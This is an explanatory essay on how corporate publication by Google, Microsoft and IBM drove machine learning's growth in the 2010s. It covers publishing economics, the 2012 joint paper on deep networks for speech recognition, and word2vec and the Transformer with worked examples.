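# How corporate publication of research helped drive the growth of machine learning in the 2010s

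## Machine learning around 2010 and the reasons a company might publish

Machine learning is the part of computer science concerned with programs that improve with experience. During the 2010s it grew from a modest academic specialty into one of the largest research fields in computing, and technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook contributed a good deal to that growth. They hired many of the field's researchers into industrial labs, which are groups inside a company whose main job is research, and let them give away much of their work. This corporate publication included papers, program code, datasets and finished models, which anyone could use, including competitors.

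A machine learning program starts as a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. To make one that recognises cats, a researcher collects photographs that people have already labelled and runs each one through the formula. The computer compares the answer with the label and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough repetitions, often many millions, most of the answers are right. This process is called training. The final numbers are called the trained weights, and anyone with a copy of them can use the model without training it again. In a neural network, the formula consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer below and passes on a result. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers.

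### A small field, mostly in universities

Perhaps 1,300 people attended NIPS (NeurIPS since 2018), the field's best-known annual meeting, in 2010. This estimate is based on a report in *The Economist*, cited in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), that attendance tripled to 3,800 over the next five years.

Neural networks were then unfashionable. Work recounts that computer scientists had largely dropped them before, at the end of the 1960s, when the computers of the day proved too limited, and that a new generation took them up again in the 1980s. By the 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred methods with tidier mathematics, such as the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of examples. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal kept working on neural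 networks with fairly small research groups.

A contest changed most people's minds about neural networks. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet, a free collection of millions of labelled photographs. From 2010 an annual competition used part of it as a benchmark, a fixed dataset and scoring rule for comparing methods. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and a program made an error whenever the right category was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet, which they had trained in under a week on two consumer graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up.

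AlexNet, the pictures it was trained on and the people who built it all came out of universities. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) emphasizes this history. The institute's directors, including Li, wrote the essay to argue for a larger university role, so it is not a neutral account, but it is right about AlexNet's origins.

Companies also published machine learning research. In *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, Jee and Sohn (2023) collected 56,981 papers published between 2006 and 2016 in the field's leading conferences and journals. About a tenth of them (5,835) had an author at one of 86 publicly traded companies that sponsored the conferences. The companies that published most, including Microsoft, Google and IBM, published about as much as a leading university.

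### How the field published

People came to machine learning from several disciplines with different publishing habits. Statisticians and neuroscientists build their careers on journal articles, which can take a year or more to get through review. Most linguists do too, though they also write books. Physicists also rely on journals, but since 1991 many had posted preprints, papers not yet accepted by a journal, on a free online server called arXiv. Computer scientists mainly reward conference papers, and Jee and Sohn note that the field's top conferences have a higher standing than all but a few journals. A conference has a fixed deadline, its reviewers decide within a few months, and the authors present the work soon after. Machine learning adopted this system, so a result could earn its authors full professional credit within a year.

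The field had also made its main journal free. The established journal, *Machine Learning*, belonged to the commercial publisher Kluwer, and in October 2001 forty members of its editorial board resigned together. In their letter, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001), they objected that full access cost institutions 1,050 dollars a year and individuals 120, that none of the money reached the authors, and that the fees excluded a much larger group of researchers worldwide who could have taken part over the internet. They supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), founded the year before, which put every article online for free and left the copyright with its author. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, and Christopher Bishop and David Heckerman, who both worked at Microsoft.

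Holte (2001), the old journal's executive editor, objected in *Constructive response and policy from Kluwer* that the letter somewhat misrepresented the position, since Kluwer had agreed to make the articles accessible to everyone online. Leslie Kaelbling, who started JMLR, disputed the timing in a message that Harnad (2001) posted. She wrote that Kluwer had begun letting authors put their papers on their own web pages only a few days earlier, just after the letter circulated. She added that she probably would not have bothered with a new journal if that had been the policy all along. If her dates are right, the resignations also helped to open up access to the old journal.

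The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), first held in May 2013 with Bengio and LeCun as chairs, went further. ICLR's *Call for Papers* told authors to post their work on arXiv before submitting it. The organisers then appointed anonymous reviewers, as usual, but published the reviews. Anyone could comment under their real name or ask to become an anonymous reviewer. Authors could reply and revise as often as they liked before the committee chose the programme in March. A rejected paper could go to another conference, though its reviews stayed on the site. According to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016), the founders wanted a conference dedicated to deep learning, and they wanted to test a publishing model better suited to a time when arXiv had already made authors' anonymity hard to guarantee.

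Companies that recruited from this field after 2012 were therefore hiring people who took open publication for granted. Work interviewed twelve machine learning researchers in 2016, and one who worked in industry told her that a lab easily gets a bad name if it does not publish quickly or openly enough. Others described publishing as the way to remain in the research community after leaving a university. Work found the interviewees through one another's recommendations and stresses that they are not a representative sample, but the expectation they describe fits the field's history. Companies could still ignore this expectation, as Apple largely did until 2016.

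### Why publishing looks like a mistake

A patent requires an inventor to disclose an invention and in return lets the inventor bar others from using it, usually for twenty years. A paper discloses the invention without giving the firm that right. Rivals can learn from it what works without the cost of finding out themselves, and publishing too early can prevent the firm from patenting the invention later. Hertzmann, in *Why Industry Research Labs Should Publish*, recalls a company lawyer who could not understand why researchers who had just invented something immediately wanted to tell all of their competitors.

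Some companies had nonetheless published research for decades. Claude Shannon published the founding paper of information theory in 1948 while at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where colleagues had just invented the transistor. AT&T held a near-monopoly of American telephone service until the 1980s, so it had few rivals who could benefit from its research. IBM ran similar large labs, and Microsoft founded Microsoft Research in 1991. Xerox's experience, however, was a warning to managers. Researchers at its PARC laboratory built a computer with a mouse and a graphical screen in the 1970s, but other firms, above all Apple and Microsoft, made the money from it.

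By the time machine learning took off, American companies in general had been publishing less research for a quarter of a century. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 4,608 listed companies with 452,297 scientific articles from 1980 to 2006. The average number of articles per publishing firm fell by about 60 percent, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Much of the fall in articles came from new firms that did little research. But companies that had already been publishing in the early 1980s also cut back by about a quarter per decade, mainly in their most-cited work. IBM published 594 articles in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, when it took out 3,626 patents.

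Arora and colleagues found that the stock market had come to put a lower value on a firm's record of publications, though not on its patents. This is evidence against the idea that firms cut back on research because it had become more expensive. Higher costs should have made the research a firm had already done more valuable, much as old houses gain value when building costs rise. Inventors still drew on science as much as before, so the most likely explanation is that firms were getting less of the benefit from the science they paid for. Arora and colleagues could not rule out that firms had merely become more secretive. Either way, Google and Facebook began publishing large amounts of machine learning research just as the older industrial giants had largely lost interest in doing their own science.

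### What a firm can get in return

In *Why do firms publish?*, Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies and sorted companies' incentives to publish into five groups: access to outside knowledge, hiring and keeping researchers, support for a patent strategy, reputation, and help in selling products.

The most influential idea here is older and concerns research more than publication. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm's people already know, because learning is cumulative. A student who has mastered algebra finds calculus easier, and an engineer who has trained networks can tell which of a hundred new papers on training them matters. A firm's own research therefore gives it both results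 and a better understanding of everyone else's research. The colleagues who have to use the knowledge need some of the background too, so one well-read expert is not enough. A firm that stays out of a subject early on may be unable to catch up later.

This explains why a company would do research, but not why it would publish, since it could do the research in secret. One reason to publish is that much of what researchers know never reaches print, and they share it with people who have something to offer in return. Rosenberg (1990), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, argued that the best way for a firm to stay in touch with a research community may be to take part in it. Hicks (1995), in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character of Knowledge*, argued that a paper is partly an advertisement, which signals that the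 firm has skills the paper doesn't describe and earns it the standing needed to trade knowledge with other laboratories. The same standing can impress investors, government agencies and expert customers, and it attracts recruits, many of whom want to keep publishing under their own names.

Complements are probably a larger reason to publish in machine learning. A complement is a product that becomes more valuable when another product is cheap or free. A company that rents out computing power gains when research software is free, because more people then have a use for computers. Data can also be a complement. Jee and Sohn cite an argument by Hartmann and Henkel that the firms publishing AI research are those with the most data, since a better learning method is worth most to whoever has the most data to train it on. A small competitor can read the paper and still lack a billion search queries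 to train on. When a technology is new, a firm may also worry less about imitation than about the field settling on somebody else's approach, and may publish to get outsiders working on its own.

A company can also publish a paper to stop others from patenting its invention. Patent offices grant patents only for new inventions, and a published idea no longer counts as new. Publishing costs less than patenting and keeps the company free to use its invention, but everyone else can use it too.

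Hertzmann, a computer graphics researcher who has spent much of his career in company labs, adds that publishing helps employees of a large company discover its own research, a benefit the economists mostly leave out. He heard that Microsoft engineers developing the Kinect, a camera that let people play video games by moving their bodies, searched online for papers on recognising human poses and found that some of the best came from Microsoft Research. His other example is the relational database, an idea that an IBM researcher published in 1970. IBM paid little attention to it until Larry Ellison had read the paper and founded Oracle on it. IBM then built a profitable database of its own. Hertzmann counts this as a gain from publishing, and IBM did profit, but the paper also led to the creation of one of its largest competitors.

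### Who builds on a company's papers

Most of these accounts concern companies' motives for publishing, but Jee and Sohn tried to measure a consequence. For each of their 5,835 company papers, they gathered the later papers in the field that cited it, then looked for patents, up to 2017, that cited any of those later papers. If a firm's own patents drew on work that outsiders had built on its publication, the firm was using an improved form of some of the knowledge it had given away.

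Jee and Sohn recorded 146 such patent applications by the company that had published the original paper and 5,533 by everyone else, about 38 times as many. Their main results come from a Cox regression, which estimates how far each factor multiplies the rate at which an event occurs. They controlled for factors such as the firm's size, its overall patenting and the record of the paper's authors. Each additional citing paper went with a rise of about 2.3 percent in the publishing firm's rate of patenting, against 0.7 percent for outsiders. An increase of 0.1 in the citing papers' similarity to the original topic, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with about 26 percent more patenting by the firm and 11 percent more by outsiders. A larger share of company authors among the citing papers was not associated with a similar advantage for the publishing firm.

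Jee and Sohn conclude that a firm can profit from publishing selectively, on subjects where many outside researchers share its interests. This is reasonable, but the percentages apply to very unequal bases. A 2.3 percent rise on the firm's 146 patents is about three patents, while a 0.7 percent rise on outsiders' 5,533 is about 38, so outsiders still collect far more of any growth. However, the outsiders include every other company and university in the world, and most of them are no threat to the firm. The study also reports only correlations. A very good paper will attract both citations and patents whether or not anyone at the firm learned from the citing work, and patents miss whatever a company keeps secret or puts straight into a product. The study supports the claim that published knowledge returns to the firm in some measure, but it cannot show that the return covers the cost.

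### The decision in numbers

Suppose a firm that rents out computing power has found a better method of machine translation. Publishing it would bring gains in hiring (H), in knowledge from outsiders' improvements to the method (K) and in sales of complements (C), here the rented computers. It would also cause a loss (L) as rivals copy the method. The firm should publish when H + K + C > L. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

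| Situation | H | K | C | L | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation is a minor free feature; full paper | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | +4 |
| Translation is a main product; full paper | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 | −8 |
| Translation is a main product; paper omits key details | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | +1 |

At first, the gains from publishing are 12 and the loss, L, is 8, so the firm publishes. Then customers start paying for translation. The method and the gains stay the same, but the loss from a rival copying the method rises to 20, so a full paper would leave the firm 8 worse off. The decision reverses once L exceeds 12, even though no one at the company has changed their mind about open science. In this example, the firm still does slightly better than it would by publishing nothing, which yields zero, if it announces the result but leaves out what a rival would need to reproduce it. Such a paper keeps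 most of the hiring benefit.

In practice nobody can fill in such a table with much confidence. L is the hardest entry to estimate because it depends on what rivals would have done without the publication. A firm that publishes loses six months' lead if a competitor was six months from the same discovery, but it may lose almost nothing if the competitor lacks the data or the computers to use the method.

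## Speech recognition: four competing groups publish their results together, 2009–2012

Speech recognition was one of the first commercial products that deep neural networks improved. Between 2009 and 2012, Microsoft, IBM and Google each adopted a method from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. Researchers from all three companies then published an explanation of it with the Toronto group, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). Google and Microsoft offered rival voice search services at the time, and IBM had worked on speech for decades.

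### How a recogniser turns sound into words

A speech recogniser of the 2000s first cut a recording into frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers summarising the sound. It then had to identify which speech sound, or phone, each frame belonged to. A phone sounds different depending on its neighbours, so engineers treated the vowel in "cat" and the vowel in "man" as separate units, and usually split each unit into a beginning, a middle and an end. They then merged the pieces that sounded alike, leaving several hundred or several thousand pieces, called states.

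A hidden Markov model treats each word as a chain of states, with probabilities for staying in a state or moving to the next, which allows for fast and slow speakers. The states are hidden because the recogniser receives only the sound. It scored each candidate sentence by combining how likely people are to say those words, how likely the states are to follow one another at that pace, and how well each frame fits its state. It then returned the sentence with the best total score.

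Engineers had long used the Gaussian mixture model to measure how well a frame fit a state. The model describes the sounds belonging to a state as a sum of bell curves, and it was easy to train on many computers at once. But as Hinton and colleagues explain, each curve was trained on only a small part of the data, and the usual version gained little from neighbouring frames, which contain much of the evidence about what a speaker is saying.

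The Toronto method kept the hidden Markov model and replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, built a version for Microsoft's voice search as follows:

1. They ran a conventional recogniser over recordings whose transcripts they already had, to mark which of 761 states each frame belonged to. These marks became the training labels.
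2. They trained the network's layers one at a time without any labels. Each layer learned to model regular patterns in the output of the layer below. This step is called pretraining.
3. They added a final layer with one output for each state and trained the whole network on the labels. The network received 11 frames at once and had to predict the state of the middle one.
4. They passed the network's probabilities to the hidden Markov model, which searched for the best sentence as before.

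The last step needs a small correction because the network gives the probability of a state given the sound, while the Markov model uses the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's figure by how common the state is gives a number proportional to the one required. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and a state of the sound "s" a probability of 0.3, and that silence makes up 30 percent of all frames and the "s" state 1 percent. The scores are 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for silence and 0.3 / 0.01 = 30 for "s". Without the division, the recogniser would be biased towards silence because recordings contain so much of it.

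### The students who carried the method

Researchers, including Hinton, had already tried neural networks on speech in the late 1980s and early 1990s. With the computers of the time, they could rarely train more than one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and the gains were too small for neural networks to replace the bell curves. In 2006 Hinton's group published the layer-by-layer pretraining method, which made deeper networks practical.

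Two of his doctoral students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, applied it in 2009 to TIMIT, a standard benchmark with about three hours of speech. In figures that Hinton and colleagues collected, a six-layer network got 22.4 percent of the phones wrong, against 24.8 percent for a model that Li Deng and Dong Yu had developed at Microsoft. At about the same time, Tara Sainath and colleagues at IBM made a similar improvement with existing techniques. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) later called the first network only slightly better than the best earlier system. Microsoft's researchers were more interested in its mistakes, which differed greatly from their own model's and suggested that the network was picking up something they had missed.

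Deng, Yu and Hinton organised a workshop on the subject at NIPS in December 2009. The abstract, NeurIPS's *Deep Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications*, described "virtually no effective communication" between machine learning and speech researchers interested in deep models. Dahl and Mohamed presented their work there to a mixed reception. In the University of Toronto's *Leading breakthroughs in speech recognition software at Microsoft, Google, IBM*, Dahl recalls "healthy skeptical concern" that the gains might not carry over to more realistic problems. This concern was reasonable, since improvements on TIMIT often failed to carry over to large vocabularies and noisy recordings.

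Microsoft invited both students to its Redmond laboratory as interns the following year. Dahl worked there with Deng and Yu on recognizing queries that people had spoken into their phones. Knies, in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*, credits Yu with making the method work on a large vocabulary by having the network predict states that depend on the neighbouring speech sounds. When the error rate fell, Yu called a colleague at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory to describe the results. Frank Seide and Gang Li, who worked there, then joined Yu in working on recognizing speech in telephone conversations.

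Mohamed also worked at IBM, according to University of Toronto Magazine, and a third Toronto student, Navdeep Jaitly, took the method to Google. Jaitly's co-authors there included Patrick Nguyen, who had prepared the voice search data for Dahl's experiments at Microsoft before changing employers in 2010. Microsoft would have struggled to keep the method to itself for long when the people who understood it moved so freely between employers. Doctoral students also need publications to start a career, so a company that wanted their help had good reason to let them publish.

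### What the companies reported

The usual measure in this field is the word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and counts the words that the recogniser replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). It divides the total by the number of words in the transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "please call my sister back before the meeting on Monday", and the recogniser prints "please call my system back before meeting on a Monday". It has replaced "sister", left out "the" and added "a". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30 percent.

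Dahl and colleagues counted incorrectly transcribed sentences instead, because the average query had only about two words and people spelled business names in several ways. The last column below gives the reduction in errors relative to the old system.

| Company and task | Hours of training speech | Old system, % error | Deep network, % error | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Bing voice search (sentences) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
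| Microsoft, Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 33% |
| Google, voice input on phones | 5,870 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 23% |
| Google, YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |
| IBM, broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7% |

The Switchboard result mattered most to outsiders because Switchboard was a public benchmark on which other groups had tested their systems for years, whereas Bing's recordings were private. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported a third fewer errors than a well-trained conventional system. Its network also did about as well as a conventional system that had learned from 2,000 hours of speech, adapted to each speaker and made several passes over every recording.

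In *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012), Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues at Google showed that the method still helped with far more data. Most of their training speech had no human transcript, so they transcribed it with Google's existing recogniser and kept the passages where its confidence scores were highest. They compared the network with Google's best conventional model for voice input, which was trained on a much larger collection of speech, so the 23 percent improvement may understate the network's advantage. On YouTube videos, the new recogniser still got nearly half the words wrong. People in videos talk about all kinds of subjects, which makes it much harder to guess a word from its context.

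The two smallest gains came on YouTube and broadcast news, where the old system adapted itself to each speaker. This is probably because the deep network already handled some of the differences between speakers. Deng and colleagues report that adapting the new networks to individual speakers helped surprisingly little. A company with a highly tuned system could therefore expect a smaller gain than the one on Switchboard, although even 7 percent was a respectable improvement in a mature field.

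The detailed experiments show that the gains came both from the deep networks Toronto supplied and from the companies' own speech research. On Bing's development data, a network with one hidden layer got 59.3 percent of sentences right when it predicted plain phone states. When it predicted Yu's context-dependent states, it got 68.1 percent right, already better than the best conventional system at 65.5 percent. Going from one hidden layer to five added only another 2.2 points. Dahl and colleagues call the choice of states the largest single source of improvement, and that choice came from the speech researchers. Depth mattered much more on Switchboard, where a network with seven hidden layers had an error rate of 19.6 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for a network with one hidden layer and the same number of weights.

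### The joint article

The 2012 article in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* had eleven authors: four from Toronto, three from Google, two from Microsoft and two from IBM. They described it as the shared views of four research groups. It explains the training procedure with its equations and gives the size of each network, the form of its input and the results on all five tasks. It also includes practical details that a company might have preferred to keep secret. A deep network had originally needed 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, which is too slow for a telephone service. The article explains how Google's researchers reduced this to 0.21 seconds on an ordinary processor by storing the weights less precisely and using faster arithmetic instructions.

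The companies kept their recordings, trained weights and production systems private. Anyone could build a network from the article, but a newcomer could not get thousands of hours of people talking to their phones. Microsoft's researchers also sought to patent part of the work. The article cites a November 2011 patent filing by Yu, Deng, Li and Seide on a different way of pretraining such networks.

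None of the eleven authors explains in the article why their employers agreed to it, so the employers' motives can only be inferred. The three companies probably gave up little by agreeing, since they had little left to hide by late 2012. Microsoft had published its main results in 2011, and Google presented its own in September 2012, two months before the joint article appeared. Rivals had also begun to use what Microsoft published. IBM's group followed a pretraining recipe similar to that of Dahl and colleagues, and Jaitly and colleagues referred readers to both Microsoft papers for the context-dependent states.

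Google had also put the method into a product before presenting it. In August, *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012) announced that the latest version of Android, Google's phone software, used a neural network to recognise speech, which cut errors by over 20 percent. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) had made a similar announcement for Microsoft in June. Both companies could therefore publish without giving up the chance to launch first.

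Three companies reporting gains on five tasks made a stronger case for the method than any one could have made alone, and each stood to gain if more students learned it and more academics improved it. Publishing together also kept the companies close to Hinton's group, whose members were becoming very valuable. A few months later, Google bought the small company that Hinton had formed with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, his partners on AlexNet.

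### What outsiders did with it

Speech researchers took up the method quickly. A speaker in a 2012 talk recorded by SuperLectures pointed to tens of papers on it at that year's Interspeech, one of the field's main conferences. Yu told Knies that deep learning had not attracted wide attention before Microsoft's result because people had tested it only on small tasks. Yu was not a neutral judge, but his explanation fits the doubts that Dahl met in 2009. The publications probably mattered most to speech researchers outside the four groups, who needed a convincing result and instructions for repeating it. IBM and Google, by contrast, could learn the method directly from Toronto's students.

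Academics also improved the method, and companies used their improvements. In 2012 Ossama Abdel-Hamid, Mohamed and two colleagues published a network that could detect the same pattern at slightly different pitches, which helped it handle differences between speakers' voices. Within a year Abdel-Hamid was extending the idea with Deng and Yu, and IBM had shown that it also worked with large vocabularies. Jee and Sohn later tried to measure this kind of return using patents.

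Pretraining, the idea that had started this work, soon turned out to be largely unnecessary. Deng and colleagues explain that with plenty of labelled speech, it mainly gave the starting weights a sensible size, which researchers could do more simply. Other groups could find this out quickly because they had the original method. That method involved a lot of guesswork, since training was too slow for anyone to test each part separately. By 2015 Google had replaced the 2012 networks with a newer kind, as Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015) announced in *Google voice search*.

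### Chips and public money

Only a company could have run Google's experiments, which used thousands of hours of recordings. It is less clear that Microsoft's experiments required a company. Dahl and colleagues used 24 hours of speech and one workstation with one graphics processor, which a university group could have afforded. Switchboard was available to academics too. Microsoft's more distinctive contributions were recordings from real customers, a strong conventional system to compare against and people who had spent their careers on speech. A university might well have shown that the method worked on realistic speech without Microsoft, though probably later.

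These results would not have been possible at the time without graphics processors. Dahl and colleagues needed about four days to train their best system. They estimated that an ordinary processor would have taken three months, which would have limited them to a handful of designs a year. Volodymyr Mnih, another Toronto student, wrote Cudamat, the library that let them use the graphics processor, and Jaitly and colleagues also used it at Google.

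Governments paid for much of the rest. Hinton's group depended on Canadian research grants and on CIFAR, a partly government-funded institute that had supported a programme on neural networks since 2004, when few companies were interested. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded the collection of TIMIT and Switchboard. The test on which Seide and colleagues cut the error rate from 27.4 to 18.5 percent came from another US government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

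## Google's language research: word2vec, the Transformer and BERT, 2013–2018

In *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, published in July 2012, Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012) of Google's research group wrote that the company's researchers worked close to its products. The same team usually explored an idea, wrote software fit for real users and helped to run the resulting service, aiming to benefit users within a few years. Google had published 13 papers in 2003 and 279 in 2011, yet some people still criticised it for publishing too little. Spector and colleagues replied that its researchers had other ways to make a difference. They also wrote that publishing brought Google feedback, better-educated recruits, collaborations and further work by others.

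Between 2013 and 2018, Google published three pieces of research on written language that changed how almost everyone in the field worked. word2vec was a fast way to turn words into lists of numbers. The Transformer was a new design for neural networks. BERT was a trained model built on that design, and outsiders could download and adapt it.

### word2vec

Most language programs at the time gave each word an arbitrary number, so "cat" was no more like "dog" than like "parliament". A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, and words with similar uses get similar lists. The idea dates from the 1980s. Bengio's group in Montreal revived it in 2003 with a neural network that predicted the next word, but such networks were slow to train. One well-known set of vectors, by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston at NEC's American laboratory, took two months.

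Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, sped up training by removing the network's hidden layer, which accounted for most of the calculation. With ten words of context, 100 numbers per word and a vocabulary of a million words, an older network with 500 hidden units uses about 511,000 weights per training example, by the paper's formulas. The simplest new model uses about 3,000. It captures less from each example but can learn from far more text in the same time.

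The text needs no labels. In the version called skip-gram, the program moves through it word by word and adjusts each word's vector so that it better predicts the words nearby. Comparing every prediction with a million alternatives would be slow, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a shortcut called negative sampling. The program takes one real neighbour and a few words drawn at random, and learns to tell them apart. It multiplies the two words' vectors number by number, adds up the results (written a · b) and turns the sum into a probability:

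probability that b is a real neighbour of a = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · b))

Suppose the text contains "the cat drinks milk", the program has reached "drinks", and the random word is "Tuesday". The vectors here have only two numbers each, and the starting values are invented.

| | Before | After one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of "drinks" | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.84, 0.51) |
| Vector of "milk" | (0.20, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.50) |
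| Vector of "Tuesday" | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.27, 0.03) |
| Probability for "milk" (should be 1) | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Probability for "Tuesday" (should be 0) | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The program shifts each vector in proportion to the error, here with a step size of 0.5. For "milk" the error is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, so its vector moves by 0.5 × 0.40 × (1.00, 0.50), or (0.20, 0.10). Because "tea" and "coffee" occur near the same words, the program pushes their vectors in the same directions, and after billions of such corrections the two vectors are similar.

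Differences between vectors also carried meaning. Mikolov and two Microsoft researchers had found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". At Google, he and his colleagues wrote a test of 19,544 analogy questions of this kind. A skip-gram model trained for three days on one processor scored 53 percent, against 25 percent for the best previously published vectors. Some of that gap came from using more text, but when skip-gram and an older network were trained on the same text, skip-gram still scored 55 percent on the questions about meaning, against 23 percent for the older network.

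The test was a little lenient because the program excluded the question's own words when it searched for the answer. Later critics pointed out that without this rule, the word nearest to "king − man + woman" is often "king" itself.

Reviewers at the first ICLR, in 2013, did not think the first word2vec paper was good enough for the main programme, so it appeared in the workshop track. Mikolov has since called this a rejection. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview*, the committee accepted 23 of 67 submissions for the main programme, sent 32 to the workshop and turned down only 12. The second paper did better at NIPS later that year, where one reviewer called it good and clear in the published reviews. The ICLR decision probably did little harm, since the first paper was already online.

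Google released the code for word2vec in the summer of 2013. The project page, dated 30 July, offers the program under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and change it, even commercially. The page also provides pre-trained vectors for 3 million words and phrases, based on about 100 billion words of Google News, and another 1.4 million for named people, places and things.

Google released the vectors but not the news articles used to train them. Cultural Cartography, a site that documents the vectors, quotes Mikolov as saying that the training took about nine hours on one machine. Many universities had a suitable machine but could not get 100 billion words of news, so the vectors gave them some of the benefit of that data. The benefit was useful but not decisive. In the second paper, cutting the training text from 33 billion words to 6 billion lowered the score on questions about phrases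 from 72 to 66 percent, and the project page listed sources of several billion words of free text.

Company strategy had little to do with the release. In 2023 Mikolov recalled waiting many months for permission to publish the code, and he doubted he would have got it without the support of two senior co-authors, Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean. The project page carries a disclaimer that word2vec is "NOT a Google product".

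A student with a few thousand labelled film reviews could now look up each word in Google's file and feed the vectors to a small network, so that the network started with some information about what the words meant. Programmers soon rewrote the tool in Python and Java, and a Stanford group published a rival set of vectors, GloVe, in 2014. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (Mikolov, Grave and colleagues, 2017) stated that many language applications relied on ready-made vectors. Mikolov, by then at Facebook, and his colleagues released a better set for free with the paper.

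In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, explained why the method worked. They showed that skip-gram with negative sampling in effect compresses a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Linguists had used such tables for decades. Two years later, researchers at Boston University and Microsoft found that the Google News vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They could test the vectors because Google had published them along with a description of the method.

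*Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) put the second word2vec paper's citations at over 40,000 when it won a prize for lasting influence. That number overstates how much was new, since Google mostly contributed speed, scale and a file that anyone could download. *10 Years of word2vec*, a blog post by dstrohmaier, argues that researchers cited the word2vec papers and neglected the earlier work those papers built on.

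### The Transformer

A word2vec file has a single vector for "bank", whether the text is about rivers or money. To deal with context, translation programs of the mid-2010s used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier words. Each step has to wait for the one before, which wastes a graphics processor built to do thousands of calculations at once. Long sentences also overload the summary. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio, in Montreal, eased this problem with attention, which lets the network look back at every word of the original sentence and weight the relevant ones more heavily. Google Translate began using recurrent networks with attention in 2016.

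In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Their network, the Transformer, dropped the word-by-word reading and relied on attention to relate the words of a sentence to one another. It multiplies each word's vector by three tables of learned weights to make three new vectors. The query represents what the word is looking for, the key what it offers to other words, and the value the information it passes on. The formula for all the words at once is:

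Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per word, and d is the length of each key. QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Without the division by √d, long vectors would produce very large scores, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word, and training would stall.

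In an example where all the figures are invented, the query for "bank" in "river bank flooded" is (2, 0, 1, 1). Each value vector has two numbers, which stand for "to do with water" and "to do with money".

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.58 | (1.0, 0.0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.21 | (0.5, 0.5) |
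| flooded | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.21 | (1.0, 0.0) |

The new vector for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values, about (0.89, 0.11). Its own value was evenly split between water and money, but adding the neighbouring words' values makes one meaning clearly dominant. In a real Transformer, the numbers don't have such neat labels. Each layer makes several of these comparisons side by side (eight in the standard version), and the program adds a signal for each word's position because the formula ignores word order. During training, the words don't have to be processed one after another, so a graphics processor can handle the whole sentence at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

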